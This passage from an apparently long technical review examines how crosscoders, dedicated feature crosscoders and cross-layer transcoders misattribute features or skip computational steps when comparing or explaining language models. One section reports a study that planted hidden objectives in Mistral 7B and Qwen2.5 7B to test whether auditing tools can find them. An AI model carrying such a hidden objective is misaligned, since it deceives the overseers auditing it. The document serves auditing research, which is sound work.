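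BatchTopK does distinguish the accurate description from the misleading one, because it limits the number of active latents and the accurate description needs only 100 activations, compared with 180 for the misleading one. BatchTopK also does not penalize decoder norms, so it does not push a useful base vector to zero during training.

However, BatchTopK is biased toward shared latents because it keeps the latents with the largest combined contribution to both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model is chosen over an exclusive latent that lowers it by 1.0 in one model, because the shared latent's total is 1.2. They tried to remove this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model. The crosscoder then had more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled, and the number of genuine ones did not rise.

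### Looking for the concept in the base model

With either error, the base model's activations still contain the supposedly missing concept. Minder and colleagues check for it with a method called Latent Scaling:

1. Record the activation f of a chat-only latent on many tokens, and take its decoder vector d for the chat model.
2. Find the number β_base that brings β_base × f × d as close as possible to the base model's activations, measured by the total squared distance.
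3. Find β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations.
4. Compute the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat.

A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models contain it equally. The best β is Σ f (d · h) / (‖d‖² Σ f²), where the sums run over all tokens and h is the activation being explained.

In the simple case where the latent is either on or off and d has length 1, β is the strength of the concept times the share of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present. Suppose the latent is active on 1,000 tokens and the concept has strength 2 whenever it occurs. If the chat model has the concept on all 1,000 tokens and the base model on 700, β_chat is 2, β_base is 1.4, and the ratio β_base/β_chat is 0.7. Even a genuinely chat-specific latent may have a β_base slightly above zero, because directions overlap in superposition.

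Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation on two parts of the activations to find out which error occurred. The first is the crosscoder's reconstruction, where a high ratio points to Latent Decoupling because other latents are supplying the concept to the base model. The second is the reconstruction error, computed with the latent itself left out, where a high ratio points to Complete Shrinkage. In the example with strengths 1 and 0.4, the error ratio would be 0.4, the true relative strength. Minder and colleagues accept a chat-only latent as genuinely chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2.

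Latent Scaling also assumes that the base model stores a concept along the same direction as the chat model, so it would miss a concept that the base model stores along another direction. This assumption is fairly safe for a model and its finetuned version. In the L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained, the two models' decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9 for 90% of the shared latents, compared with 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

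### How many chat-only latents survive

Minder and colleagues applied this to Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer, each with 73,728 latents and about 100 active per token. By the norm measure, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134.

Minder and colleagues rejected 2,132 of the 3,176 latents (67%) because their ratios were above 0.6. That leaves 1,044, but 0.6 is a lenient cutoff. Only 13 of the L1 crosscoder's latents had ratios below 0.2, compared with 301 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's. The number kept depends heavily on the cutoff, but BatchTopK did better at every cutoff they tried.

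Some latents also showed direct signs of decoupling. In 109 cases, a chat-only latent's vector had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a base-only latent's vector. About 60% of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts. In such a pair, the two models may represent the concept identically but use it on different occasions. Whether that counts as a shared feature depends on how "shared" is defined. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no comparable pairs.

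The pattern was similar for other models. In the table, a latent counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

| Finetuned model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | none to test |
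| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | none to test |

The last two rows compare a model already trained for chat or reasoning with a version trained further on a narrow subject. BatchTopK made no false attributions there, but only because no latent reached the norm cutoff. The medical model had 13 BatchTopK latents with ratios below 0.2, so the cutoff of 0.9 missed some apparently genuine differences.

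The results don't depend on one team's training code. Minder and colleagues also found both errors in a smaller L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained on the same layer of the same Gemma models. Decoupling seemed less common there, though, since only 18% of its 265 chat-only latents fell within the central 95% of the values for shared latents.

### Whether the latents carry the chat behavior

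Latent Scaling uses the crosscoder's own activations and vectors, so Minder and colleagues added a test based on the network's output. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer and added the contributions of a chosen set of latents, using the chat decoder vectors. They then ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how much the predictions differed from the chat model's normal ones, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the chosen latents capture what the chat model has and the base model lacks, the divergence should fall.

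On 512 conversations, adding all the latents reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over nine tokens near the start. The two crosscoders did almost equally well. Minder and colleagues also took the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ from each crosscoder and split them in half by Δ. For BatchTopK, the higher half reduced the early divergence by 50% and the lower half by 6%. But for L1, the higher half did no better than the lower half, and sometimes worse. When they ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the higher-ranked half nearly matched BatchTopK at the start of responses.

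The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned latents that matter for chat behavior, but its decoder norms did not show which ones. This is good evidence for Latent Scaling, because neither the crosscoder's loss nor the ratios use the chat model's output.

Even so, the crosscoders captured only part of the difference between the models. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the part they did reconstruct. Some of what the latents capture may be simple. About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at those markers alone reduced the divergence as much as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly more.

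Minder and colleagues add that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept the model learned in finetuning from an old one that finetuning made active in new situations. This distinction might matter a lot to an auditor, because if the concept is old, the base model could probably be made to show the behavior too.

### Shared latents with unrelated directions

The opposite error is to call a latent shared when it matches nothing the models have in common. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small language models separately from scratch and compared them. One was a dense transformer, and the other was a mixture-of-experts model (MoE), in which a router in each layer picks a few of several MLPs for each token. Both had five layers and were trained on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and children's stories.

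A standard crosscoder on the third layer classed many latents as shared even though each latent's two decoder vectors had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the method overestimates how much two very different models share.

They then reserved some latents as shared, giving each a single decoder vector for both models and a lower sparsity penalty. Earlier work, mostly on finetuned models, had recommended a penalty 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one. A penalty that low gave poor reconstructions here, and they needed about 0.7 times the normal one. The reserved latents had a similarity of about 1 because their vectors are the same by design. Among the other latents with similar norms in both models, similarities stayed low, and some were close to −1.

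When two models were trained separately, low cosine similarity between feature directions is weak evidence that a concept is not shared. Because a model's residual stream has no preferred axes, one could reverse the sign of its every entry and adjust the weights to compensate, without changing any output. The original and altered models would share every concept, but their corresponding directions would all have a cosine similarity of −1. Other rotations would produce similarities near zero.

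A finetuned model starts from its base model's weights, so a changed direction is more informative when comparing those two models. Almost all the latents shared by the base and finetuned versions of Claude 3 Sonnet had closely aligned vectors, but a few thousand had vectors with very low or negative correlation. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the finetuned model was using an existing concept in a new way, but they had not investigated this.

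For separately trained models, a fairer test would fit one linear map from the first model's activations to the second's, then check whether it takes each shared latent's direction in the first model to its direction in the second. Because the same map has to work for thousands of latents, a match would be evidence that the latent is really shared. Without such a test, a "shared" latent shows only that one pattern of activity helps to reconstruct both models' activations. Two different concepts, one in each model, could also produce that pattern if they occur on the same tokens.

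The exclusive latents in this study are also hard to interpret. Chaudhari and colleagues counted 3,226 for the dense model and 910 for the mixture-of-experts model, and concluded that the latter learns fewer unique features. But the norm differences didn't fall into three clear groups, so the counts depend on the choice of cutoffs. Chaudhari and colleagues used 0.3 and 0.7, which are much closer to the middle than those Minder and colleagues used. Overall activation scale can also matter. In Gemma, the chat model's larger activations shifted the whole distribution of Δ toward that model. And with only one model of each kind, the comparison can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the random seed. Comparing two dense models with different seeds would provide a baseline.

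### Making exclusivity part of the design

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) observed that crosscoders favor shared latents, so they built the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which divides its latents into three fixed sets before training. In the main version, 5% of the latents belong to model A, 5% to model B, and 90% to both. A latent in A's set cannot read from B or help reconstruct it, so its decoder vector for B is exactly zero.

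One study compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, which come from different companies and split text into different tokens. It paired their activations by matching stretches of text. For example, if one model had "1989" as a single token and the other had "198" and "9", the study paired the activation on "1989" with the one on "9". This matching worked on over 99% of the sample texts.

In a DFC, exclusivity is a built-in assumption. A DFC with 131,072 latents reserves 6,554 exclusively for each model, whether or not that model has 6,554 exclusive features. The number of exclusive latents is therefore not evidence about the models, and any evidence has to come from what the latents do.

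Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial data, where they knew which concepts were shared and which were exclusive. They represented 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space and made about 51 of them exclusive to each of two imaginary models. They then distorted the second model's directions with a random linear map and a shift to imitate a different architecture. They counted a latent as recovering a concept if the two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

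The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when there were fewer latents than concepts. That is probably the realistic case, since a language model may well have more features than any crosscoder has latents. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with the DFC.

In most settings the DFC also had more false positives. Some of its exclusive latents matched shared concepts, and others matched no concept. This is expected if the reserved set is larger than the number of exclusive concepts, because the spare latents can still lower the loss by representing something shared. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the trade-off worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. That is reasonable if there is a good way to check the flagged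 features.

### An exclusivity score from outside the crosscoder

For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken check exclusivity without using the crosscoder's alignment of the two models. They train a linear map with a shift directly between the models' activations, a technique called model stitching. The test of a latent from model A then has four steps:

1. Use the map to translate the latent's decoder vector into model B's space.
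2. Add the original vector to A's activations and the translated one to B's, at a range of strengths, while the models answer open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
3. Have a language model rate how similar the two changes in behavior are, from 1 to 5.
4. Subtract the rating from 6, so that 5 means highly exclusive and 1 means fully shared.

They drew 500 latents from each set and kept only those that were interpretable and had a clear effect in their own model. For comparison, they took the 500 latents per model with the most unequal norms from a standard crosscoder. Even these had vectors for the other model, typically about an eighth as long on the Llama side and a fifth on the Qwen side. The DFC's exclusive latents scored 5 more often and 1 less often than the crosscoder's. The two tools' shared latents scored nearly the same.

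This supports the claim that the DFC is better at isolating exclusive latents, but it doesn't establish that any particular latent is exclusive. A latent also scores 5 if the map translates it badly. In one published example, a latent made Llama talk about floating islands, while the translated vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The judge found no similarity, so the latent scored 5, even though Qwen presumably has a representation of islands too. Qwen also repeated phrases about "the user" when steered with translated vectors for unrelated latents, so the repetition may be a general effect of steering Qwen strongly.

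Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that one model has a direction with no direct linear counterpart in the other, not that the other model lacks the concept. Their best-known example is a latent in Qwen's set that represents alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Adding its vector made Qwen produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and subtracting it made Qwen answer more truthfully. Steering had almost no effect on this behavior in Llama. Llama surely has some representation of the party's positions, but it apparently lacks a direction that plays the same role.

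Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on the pair, varying the seed or the size of the exclusive sets, and this latent appeared in all five. A latent for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in four, and narrower latents on subjects such as Taiwan appeared in only two or three. Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior, and they recommend the method as a first screening. In early trials on base and finetuned models, they also found "mirror features", where each model gets its own latent for what seems to be the same concept. These closely resemble Latent Decoupling, so reserving latents does not prevent that problem.

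### Comparisons with a known answer

One way to measure these errors is to compare a model with an exact copy of itself. The copies share every feature, so any latent labelled exclusive is mislabelled. A DFC would still have 6,554 exclusive latents for each copy. The exclusivity score should reveal the mislabelling, because the best map between identical models is the identity and both copies should respond to steering in the same way. Latent Scaling should too, because β_base and β_chat would be equal and every ratio would be 1.

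Comparing a model with an exact copy of itself would be too easy a test for an L1 crosscoder. Decoupling could still occur, but Complete Shrinkage could not, because it requires a concept to be weaker in one model than in the other. A harder control would be to continue training the base model for a while on its original kind of data, which would slightly shift the strengths of many concepts but should introduce few new ones. Exclusive latents beyond the number found in this control would be better candidates for real effects of finetuning.

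The reverse control is to add a known difference and check whether the tool finds it. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained small sets of additional weights that gave Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B a hidden objective to promote a fictional dessert brand, the ancient theory of planetary epicycles, or the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

To build their tool, they first train a crosscoder-like dictionary on four other models and fit a linear decoder that reconstructs the new model's activations from it. They then train a separate SAE on whatever this reconstruction misses. In all six runs, the latent for the planted objective ranked first in this SAE. On Mistral, neither an ordinary SAE nor a two-model crosscoder ranked the planted objective first.

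This shows that fitting the shared part first can help find a real addition, but not that everything in the second dictionary is one. The first dictionary left 31% to 53% of the variance unexplained even in the models it was trained on, and 59% and 73% in Mistral and Qwen. A concept that all five models share could therefore end up in the leftover part because the first dictionary reconstructs it poorly, much as in Complete Shrinkage. For this reason, Wu and Che describe their findings about Qwen's political framing as relative to the four comparison models. A planted objective is also an unusually distinct target, and ordinary finetuning may leave fainter traces.

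### Deciding about a single latent

Whether a feature is exclusive to one model depends on what "exclusive" means. The other model might lack the concept, represent it along a different direction, or represent it in the same way but use it in different contexts. Decoder norms alone do not distinguish these cases.

One latent in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma is active on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb. Its Δ is 0.94. Its error ratio is about 0 and its reconstruction ratio is 0.22, so the base model contains little along the latent's direction when the latent is active. The latent also has an effect in the chat model. When Minder and colleagues added its vector while the chat model read the question "How do I make cheese?", the model began by declining to give instructions, citing safety precautions among other things.

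The base model could still represent the harmfulness of requests along another direction. To check, one could train a linear classifier to predict the latent's activity from the base model's activations, and test it on kinds of requests that were not in its training data. The classifier would have to be more accurate than one trained on activations from a copy of the base model with random weights. If it were, the base model would already contain the information, and only the chat model's way of representing it would be new.

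The next step would be to test by intervention whether the base model uses that information. If removing the classifier's direction from the base model changed how it continues harmful requests, the base model would already have been using the concept. The latent's direction could be removed from the chat model and added to the base model. If the chat model then refused less and the base model refused more, finetuning would have strengthened a signal that the base model's later layers could already act on. If adding the direction increased refusals in the chat model but had no effect in the base model, finetuning would have changed the later layers as well.

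A failed search is harder to interpret. A linear classifier can miss a concept that the model represents, while a flexible one can compute the concept itself even if the model doesn't represent it. Alignment maps have the same problem. The best available evidence that a latent is exclusive to one model would be that it recurs across several seeds, that linear searches of the other model fail to find it, and that the same searches succeed for latents known to be shared.

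## Whether cross-layer tools show the layers and steps the model uses

Researchers also use crosscoders and CLTs to find which layers of a network perform a computation. A crosscoder latent with long decoder vectors at eight layers suggests that the feature is present at all eight. An arrow in a CLT graph straight from an early latent to the output suggests that the network gets there in one step. But both tools produce shorter descriptions by merging copies of a feature into one latent, which could hide work that the network does in between.

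### What a crosscoder latent reads

The usual way to see how many layers a latent spans is to compare its decoder norms. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, checked this measure against another one. For each latent they calculate a dependence on every layer, and define the latent's coherence as

coherence = (sum of the dependences on all layers) / (largest dependence on any one layer)

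With eight layers, coherence runs from 1, for a latent that depends on a single layer, to 8, for a latent that depends equally on all of them. Norm coherence uses the latent's decoder norm at each layer to measure how much it depends on that layer. For functional coherence, the researchers set one layer's activation to zero at the crosscoder's input, leave the other layers unchanged, and record the relative change in the latent's activation, averaged over many tokens.

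Suppose a latent's dependences are 1.0, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, with zero for the other three layers. They add up to 2.0 and the largest is 1.0, so the coherence is 2.0. The latent responds to five layers, but mostly to two of them.

Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight middle layers of four language models. On Pythia 410M, average norm coherence was above 7, but average functional coherence was only about 2. They concluded that standard crosscoders largely fail to learn cross-layer features and that decoder norms conceal this.

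Decoder norms are a poor guide to which layers a latent reads from, because they describe the layers it writes to. Functional coherence instead describes which layers the latent's encoder relies on. Suppose a feature is present at strength 1 in all eight layers. An encoder could detect it from layer 4 alone, or take an eighth of its signal from each layer. The latent's activation and decoder vectors would be the same either way, but its functional coherence would be 1 in the first case and 8 in the second. So a latent with a functional coherence of 2 can still represent a feature that is present in all eight layers. To check a particular layer, one could delete the latent's decoder vector there and measure how much worse the reconstruction of that layer becomes.

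### Factorizing and masking

Demou and colleagues attribute the low functional coherence to two properties of the standard design. A latent's weights at different layers are not tied together, and the loss does not discourage a latent from relying on a single layer. Their alternative, the fmxcoder, changes both properties.

The change to the weights is a factorization. A standard crosscoder learns a separate encoder vector for every latent at every layer. An fmxcoder instead computes each weight from three small matrices:

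weight for entry j of the activation, latent i and layer l = trace(Aⱼ Bᵢ Cₗ)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Because all latents share the layer matrices C, their patterns over the layers must come from a common family. The decoder works the same way. The researchers chose the matrix sizes so that an fmxcoder has about as many parameters as the crosscoder it replaces.

The training change is layer masking. On each token, the training code sets each layer's input to zero with 5% probability, but the fmxcoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. At least one layer is zeroed on about a third of tokens. A latent that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is zeroed, so training favors latents that read several.

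Factorization and masking together roughly doubled the average functional coherence on Pythia 410M. Factorization alone left it near 2, and it rose steadily with the masking rate, to about 4 at 10%. The rise mainly shows that the training worked as designed, because masking trains the latents to withstand the loss of a layer and functional coherence measures how they respond to that loss. It is weak evidence that the fmxcoder found features the crosscoder had missed.

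Probing scores are more independent because the training objective does not include them. Demou and colleagues used six classification tasks, such as identifying a news article's topic or the language of a parliamentary speech. For each task, they picked the single latent that best separated the classes and tested it on held-out examples. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that belong to the class with the share of examples in the class that the latent flags.

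| Model | SAEs on single layers | Standard crosscoder | Factorized | Factorized and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia 410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Both versions had better probing scores than the standard crosscoder on all four models, and the version without masking scored highest on each. On Pythia 410M, factorization raised the probing score by 27 points without raising functional coherence. Adding masking then raised functional coherence but lowered the probing score by 6 points. So the better probing scores don't come from latents that read more layers.

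The fmxcoders also cut the squared reconstruction error by 25–50%. This somewhat supports the assumption behind the factorization, because forcing latents to share patterns across layers should have raised the error if the real patterns had little in common. But the factorized weights might just be easier to train. Running the same comparison on a network with random weights would help distinguish the two explanations.

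Demou and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, sort latents into those that respond to a meaning and those that respond to a surface pattern such as digits or punctuation. On Gemma 2 2B, the number that respond to a meaning rose from 405 to 3,319. In that fmxcoder, a latent for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9 and a digit detector had 1.0, although their norm coherences were similar (6.7 and 5.8). These counts cover only the version with masking, so it's unclear from them which of the two changes caused the increase. The researchers add that GPT-4o-mini doesn't always make this distinction reliably and that each result comes from a single training run.

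### A two-step network with a one-step explanation

A CLT graph goes further than a crosscoder, because it also describes which feature causes which. Georg Lange and colleagues tested this in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* with a network whose mechanism they had written by hand. It computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network has two MLP layers. The neurons in the first layer are

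e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the single neuron in the second layer is

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1. If c is also true and d is false, g is 1 and i = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. If only one XOR is true, the sum is 1 and i is 0. The output therefore depends on intermediate results from the first layer.

The researchers trained a CLT and a PLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents per layer. Both reconstructed every MLP output perfectly, but with enough pressure toward sparsity, the CLT never used a second-layer latent. Only eight of its first-layer latents were ever active, and together they worked as a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote directly to the second layer's output. The CLT therefore represents the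 network as computing the answer from the inputs in one step.

A PLT can't take this shortcut, because its first-layer latents write only to the first layer's output. The PLT's second-layer latent was active exactly when the expression was true. The inputs a to d were still in the residual stream, so this latent could have read them directly, but it learned to read only e to h, as the real neuron does.

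In online discussion of the work, one reader suggested looking for inputs on which the CLT and the network disagree. Such an input isn't hard to construct. Suppose a CLT has a latent that computes ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) and three more with the signs changed for the other true combinations. These four latents reproduce i exactly on the 16 ordinary inputs. When a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, the network's e is 2 and its other first-layer neurons are 0, so i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. All four CLT latents are 0, so the CLT's output is 0.

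The same reader cared about unfaithful circuits only when they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two networks might multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, and no input would reveal the difference. The steps matter to someone who wants to know whether a model works through a problem or recalls the answer.

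### Why the loss favors fewer steps

Once a CLT latent is active, writing to more layers adds little to the usual penalty, which depends on the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a concatenated length of √9 = 3. If the penalty summed the vectors' lengths instead, the total would be 9, the same as for nine latents that each write to one layer. With TopK, the extra vectors add no penalty.

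Lange and colleagues therefore regard summing the norms as the most promising fix, though they had not tried it. Another reader had tried it while training CLTs for Qwen 3, a family of open models, and saw little change in how the active latents were distributed over the layers.

This may be because the tanh function in the CLT's penalty levels off at 1. The table gives the penalty, without the factor λ, for an activation of 1 and decoder vectors of length 1 at nine layers.

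| Constant c | One latent, joined length | One latent, summed norms | Nine latents, one layer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.85 |

Summing the norms removes the discount if c is small, but if c is large, the penalty on a single latent has already leveled off, so changing how the length is measured has almost no effect. Applying a separate tanh to each layer and then summing would remove the discount in both cases.

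A lookup table that skips steps can need many more latents than the original computation needs neurons. If the toy network combined ten XORs instead of two, it would need 20 neurons in the first layer and one in the second. A one-step table would need a latent for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 true combinations. Lange and colleagues accept that such shortcuts may be impractical in larger networks, where a CLT might have to learn the real intermediate steps. But CLTs have many latents, and language contains many common phrases that a single latent could cover.

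### Where the latents are in real models

If CLTs move computation into early latents, they should have more active latents in early layers than PLTs do. Lange and colleagues trained both tools on GPT-2 small with 10,000 latents per layer. They trained the PLTs for all layers jointly, like the CLT, to make the losses comparable. The CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while the PLTs had similar numbers in all layers.

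They also compared graphs from existing tools for Gemma 2 2B, on a mix of memorized text, handwritten prompts and ordinary sentences. With PLTs, contributions to the most likely next token accumulated roughly evenly over the layers. With the CLT, nearly all of them came from latents in the first two layers. Different teams trained the two tools, so differences in training may explain part of the contrast.

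Neither result distinguishes skipped steps from the merging that CLTs are meant to do. If a feature appears in the first layer and the next eleven only amplify it, PLTs need twelve latents, while a CLT needs just one, in the first layer. Lange and colleagues also note that a persistent feature and a shortcut past the intermediate layers can look identical in a CLT.

The concentration in the first layer is also not universal. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained CLTs on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B. Their method keeps the 360 strongest latents per token over the whole model, an average of 10 per layer, and their distribution across layers is learned in training. Layer 16 had the most, with 14.4, and layer 36 had 0.9. A second CLT, with a JumpReLU rule and a penalty that counts only active latents, also peaked at layer 16. In both CLTs, a latent counted the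 same however many later layers it wrote to, yet most of the latents were not in the earliest layers.

The middle layers are also the hardest to reconstruct in this model, which probably explains the peak. The earliest layers still had more latents than their difficulty would suggest (13.8 in layer 3), which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to the small penalty for extra writing that Lange and colleagues had described. Layer 36 shows that a CLT can work with very few latents in a late layer, because earlier latents write to it. The study compared several kinds of CLT but no PLTs, and it did not test whether those late layers depend on intermediate results.

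A comparison in an image model gave a different result. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs and PLTs on CLIP, which splits an image into patches and adds one token to summarize the whole image. In their CLTs, most of each MLP's output for the patches came from latents in the same layer, while the output for the summary token came from latents in many layers.

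Replacing all the MLPs for all the tokens lowered classification accuracy from 80.4% to 70.1% with PLTs and 68.9% with CLTs on one dataset, and from 61.7% to 53.9% with PLTs and 51.1% with CLTs on another. Replacing only the last five layers barely lowered accuracy with either tool. Accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer one tool's explanations over the other's.

Chatzoudis and colleagues also removed the source layer that the CLT ranked as contributing most to the last MLP's output. Accuracy on the first dataset dropped from 80.5% to about 75%, while keeping only the top four layers preserved it. They call this faithful attribution. But the experiment removed terms from the CLT's own sum, so it shows which terms the reconstruction depends on. A CLT that skipped a step in the model's computation could pass this test just as well.

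### The MIT License

Lange and colleagues became concerned about CLTs because results that looked robust with PLTs often did not appear with CLTs. Their main example is the MIT License, a standard software license that Gemma 2 2B has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with near certainty.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late latents combine to produce this prediction. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs and is active on lists of them. This suggests that the model applies general knowledge of grammar and adds a correction for the memorized text. In the CLT graph, a latent for "sell" and a latent for the commas in this list connect mostly to latents in the first two layers, which respond to individual tokens or are active almost everywhere. This graph suggests instead that the model memorized the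 sentence and does not use grammar.

The researchers found no counterpart to the verb latents in the CLT, so they tested whether those latents were specific to the license. The latents were active at the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. When they reversed the latents' contribution and set it to 0.7 times its normal strength, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same change also turned the predicted verbs into "-ing" forms in a license the researchers had made up.

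This is good evidence that Gemma has a general direction for verb form and that later layers respond to it, but weaker evidence that the model needs this direction to complete the real license. A direction can control an output that the network normally produces by other means, as with the parasite features. A better test would be to remove the verb latents' contribution without reversing it and check whether "sell" becomes less likely.

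Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right here and that the intermediate steps may be artifacts of the PLT. PLTs can also be wrong. In Chris Olah's toy model of absolute values, in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, an ordinary transcoder can match a network's outputs by a different mechanism. One reader objected that the license example shows only that this CLT missed a feature. Lange replied that the loss makes such misses systematic, and that the team was looking for more cases.

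A behavior that researchers have already explained would be an easier test. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used a known GPT-2 circuit that completes a range of years with a later year. The CLT recovered interesting structure without much guidance, but there were also hints that sparse tools may break up the computation differently.

### What the standard tests can detect

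The developers of CLTs recognized this risk from the start. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path from prompt to output of 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. They consider shorter paths a major advantage of CLTs but also describe a case where the shortening may mislead. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph has a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, which the CLT merges into latents at layer 1. Some of the Copenhagen latents in the PLT graph also activate a latent for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. They write that the CLT is unfaithful if the interaction also happens in the network.

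Part of the merging is probably harmless. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and each layer rescales it before reading it. Information from earlier layers therefore fades unless later layers amplify it. A chain of near-identical latents may only reflect this repeated amplification.

Reconstruction scores can't show whether a cross-layer tool has found the layers and steps the model uses. The replacement score, for example, is the share of the influence on the output that runs from the prompt through latents without passing through error terms. For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a score of 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with PLTs. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, reached about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B with an open-source CLT library. The CLT for the XOR network reconstructs everything, so it would score 1 even though its circuit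 is wrong.

Interventions are a stricter test. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every latent in the graph, one at a time, and measured how much each later latent's activation changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence the graph assigned to each pair was 0.72, so the graphs predict fairly well which latents affect which others.

But some of this agreement is automatic. The researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, so adding or removing one latent's vectors has a direct effect on another latent almost by construction. They say that such effects are confirmed "for free", and that the real test is whether indirect effects appear as predicted.

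Even correct indirect effects wouldn't show that a circuit had skipped a step. In the XOR network, when a and c are true and b and d are false, one CLT latent is active and accounts for e = 1, g = 1 and i = 1. Switching it off in the network removes e and g. The second layer then computes ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, so i disappears, as the one-step circuit predicts. The wrong circuit gives the right prediction because removing the cause of an intermediate result also removes everything that depends on that result.

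Ameisen and colleagues ran another test that could have exposed the problem. They disturbed the activations in both the network and its CLT substitute, then compared the effects in later layers. Subtracting e from the residual stream of the XOR network makes i drop to 0. In the CLT substitute, i stays at 1 because no second-layer latent reads e. With a PLT, i drops as it does in the network. A CLT that skipped many steps should therefore do worse than PLTs on this test.

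In the 18-layer model, the changes in the network and in the CLT substitute had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4 one layer after the disturbance. The errors compounded over later layers. PLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities, but their squared error was lower after one layer and grew slightly faster over several.

This is the best evidence so far that CLTs do not skip far more steps than PLTs. It isn't decisive, because both tools diverged so much from the network that other errors may have masked a difference. One likely source of error is that neither tool recalculates the rescaling of the residual stream after a disturbance. The figures are also averages, so a CLT could still have badly shortened particular circuits.

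Testing single circuits is also difficult. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that most latents in a CLT have no effect when removed individually. On average, only about 185 latents per circuit had any effect in Gemma 2 2B, and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B. The paper attributes this to redundancy. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of latents, often pushed them below zero, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Such strong interventions can confirm that a group matters, but they provide little evidence about the order in which the network uses its parts.

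### Blocking the handoff between layers

A more direct test is to leave the early feature in place but prevent one later layer from using it. Lange and colleagues propose such an inter-layer ablation, and in their toy network they confirmed that breaking the connection between the two layers breaks the computation. For a CLT latent that writes at layer 5 and again at layer 9, the test could go as follows:

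1. Run the network on a prompt where the latent is active, and record the output of the layer 9 MLP along the latent's decoder direction for that layer.
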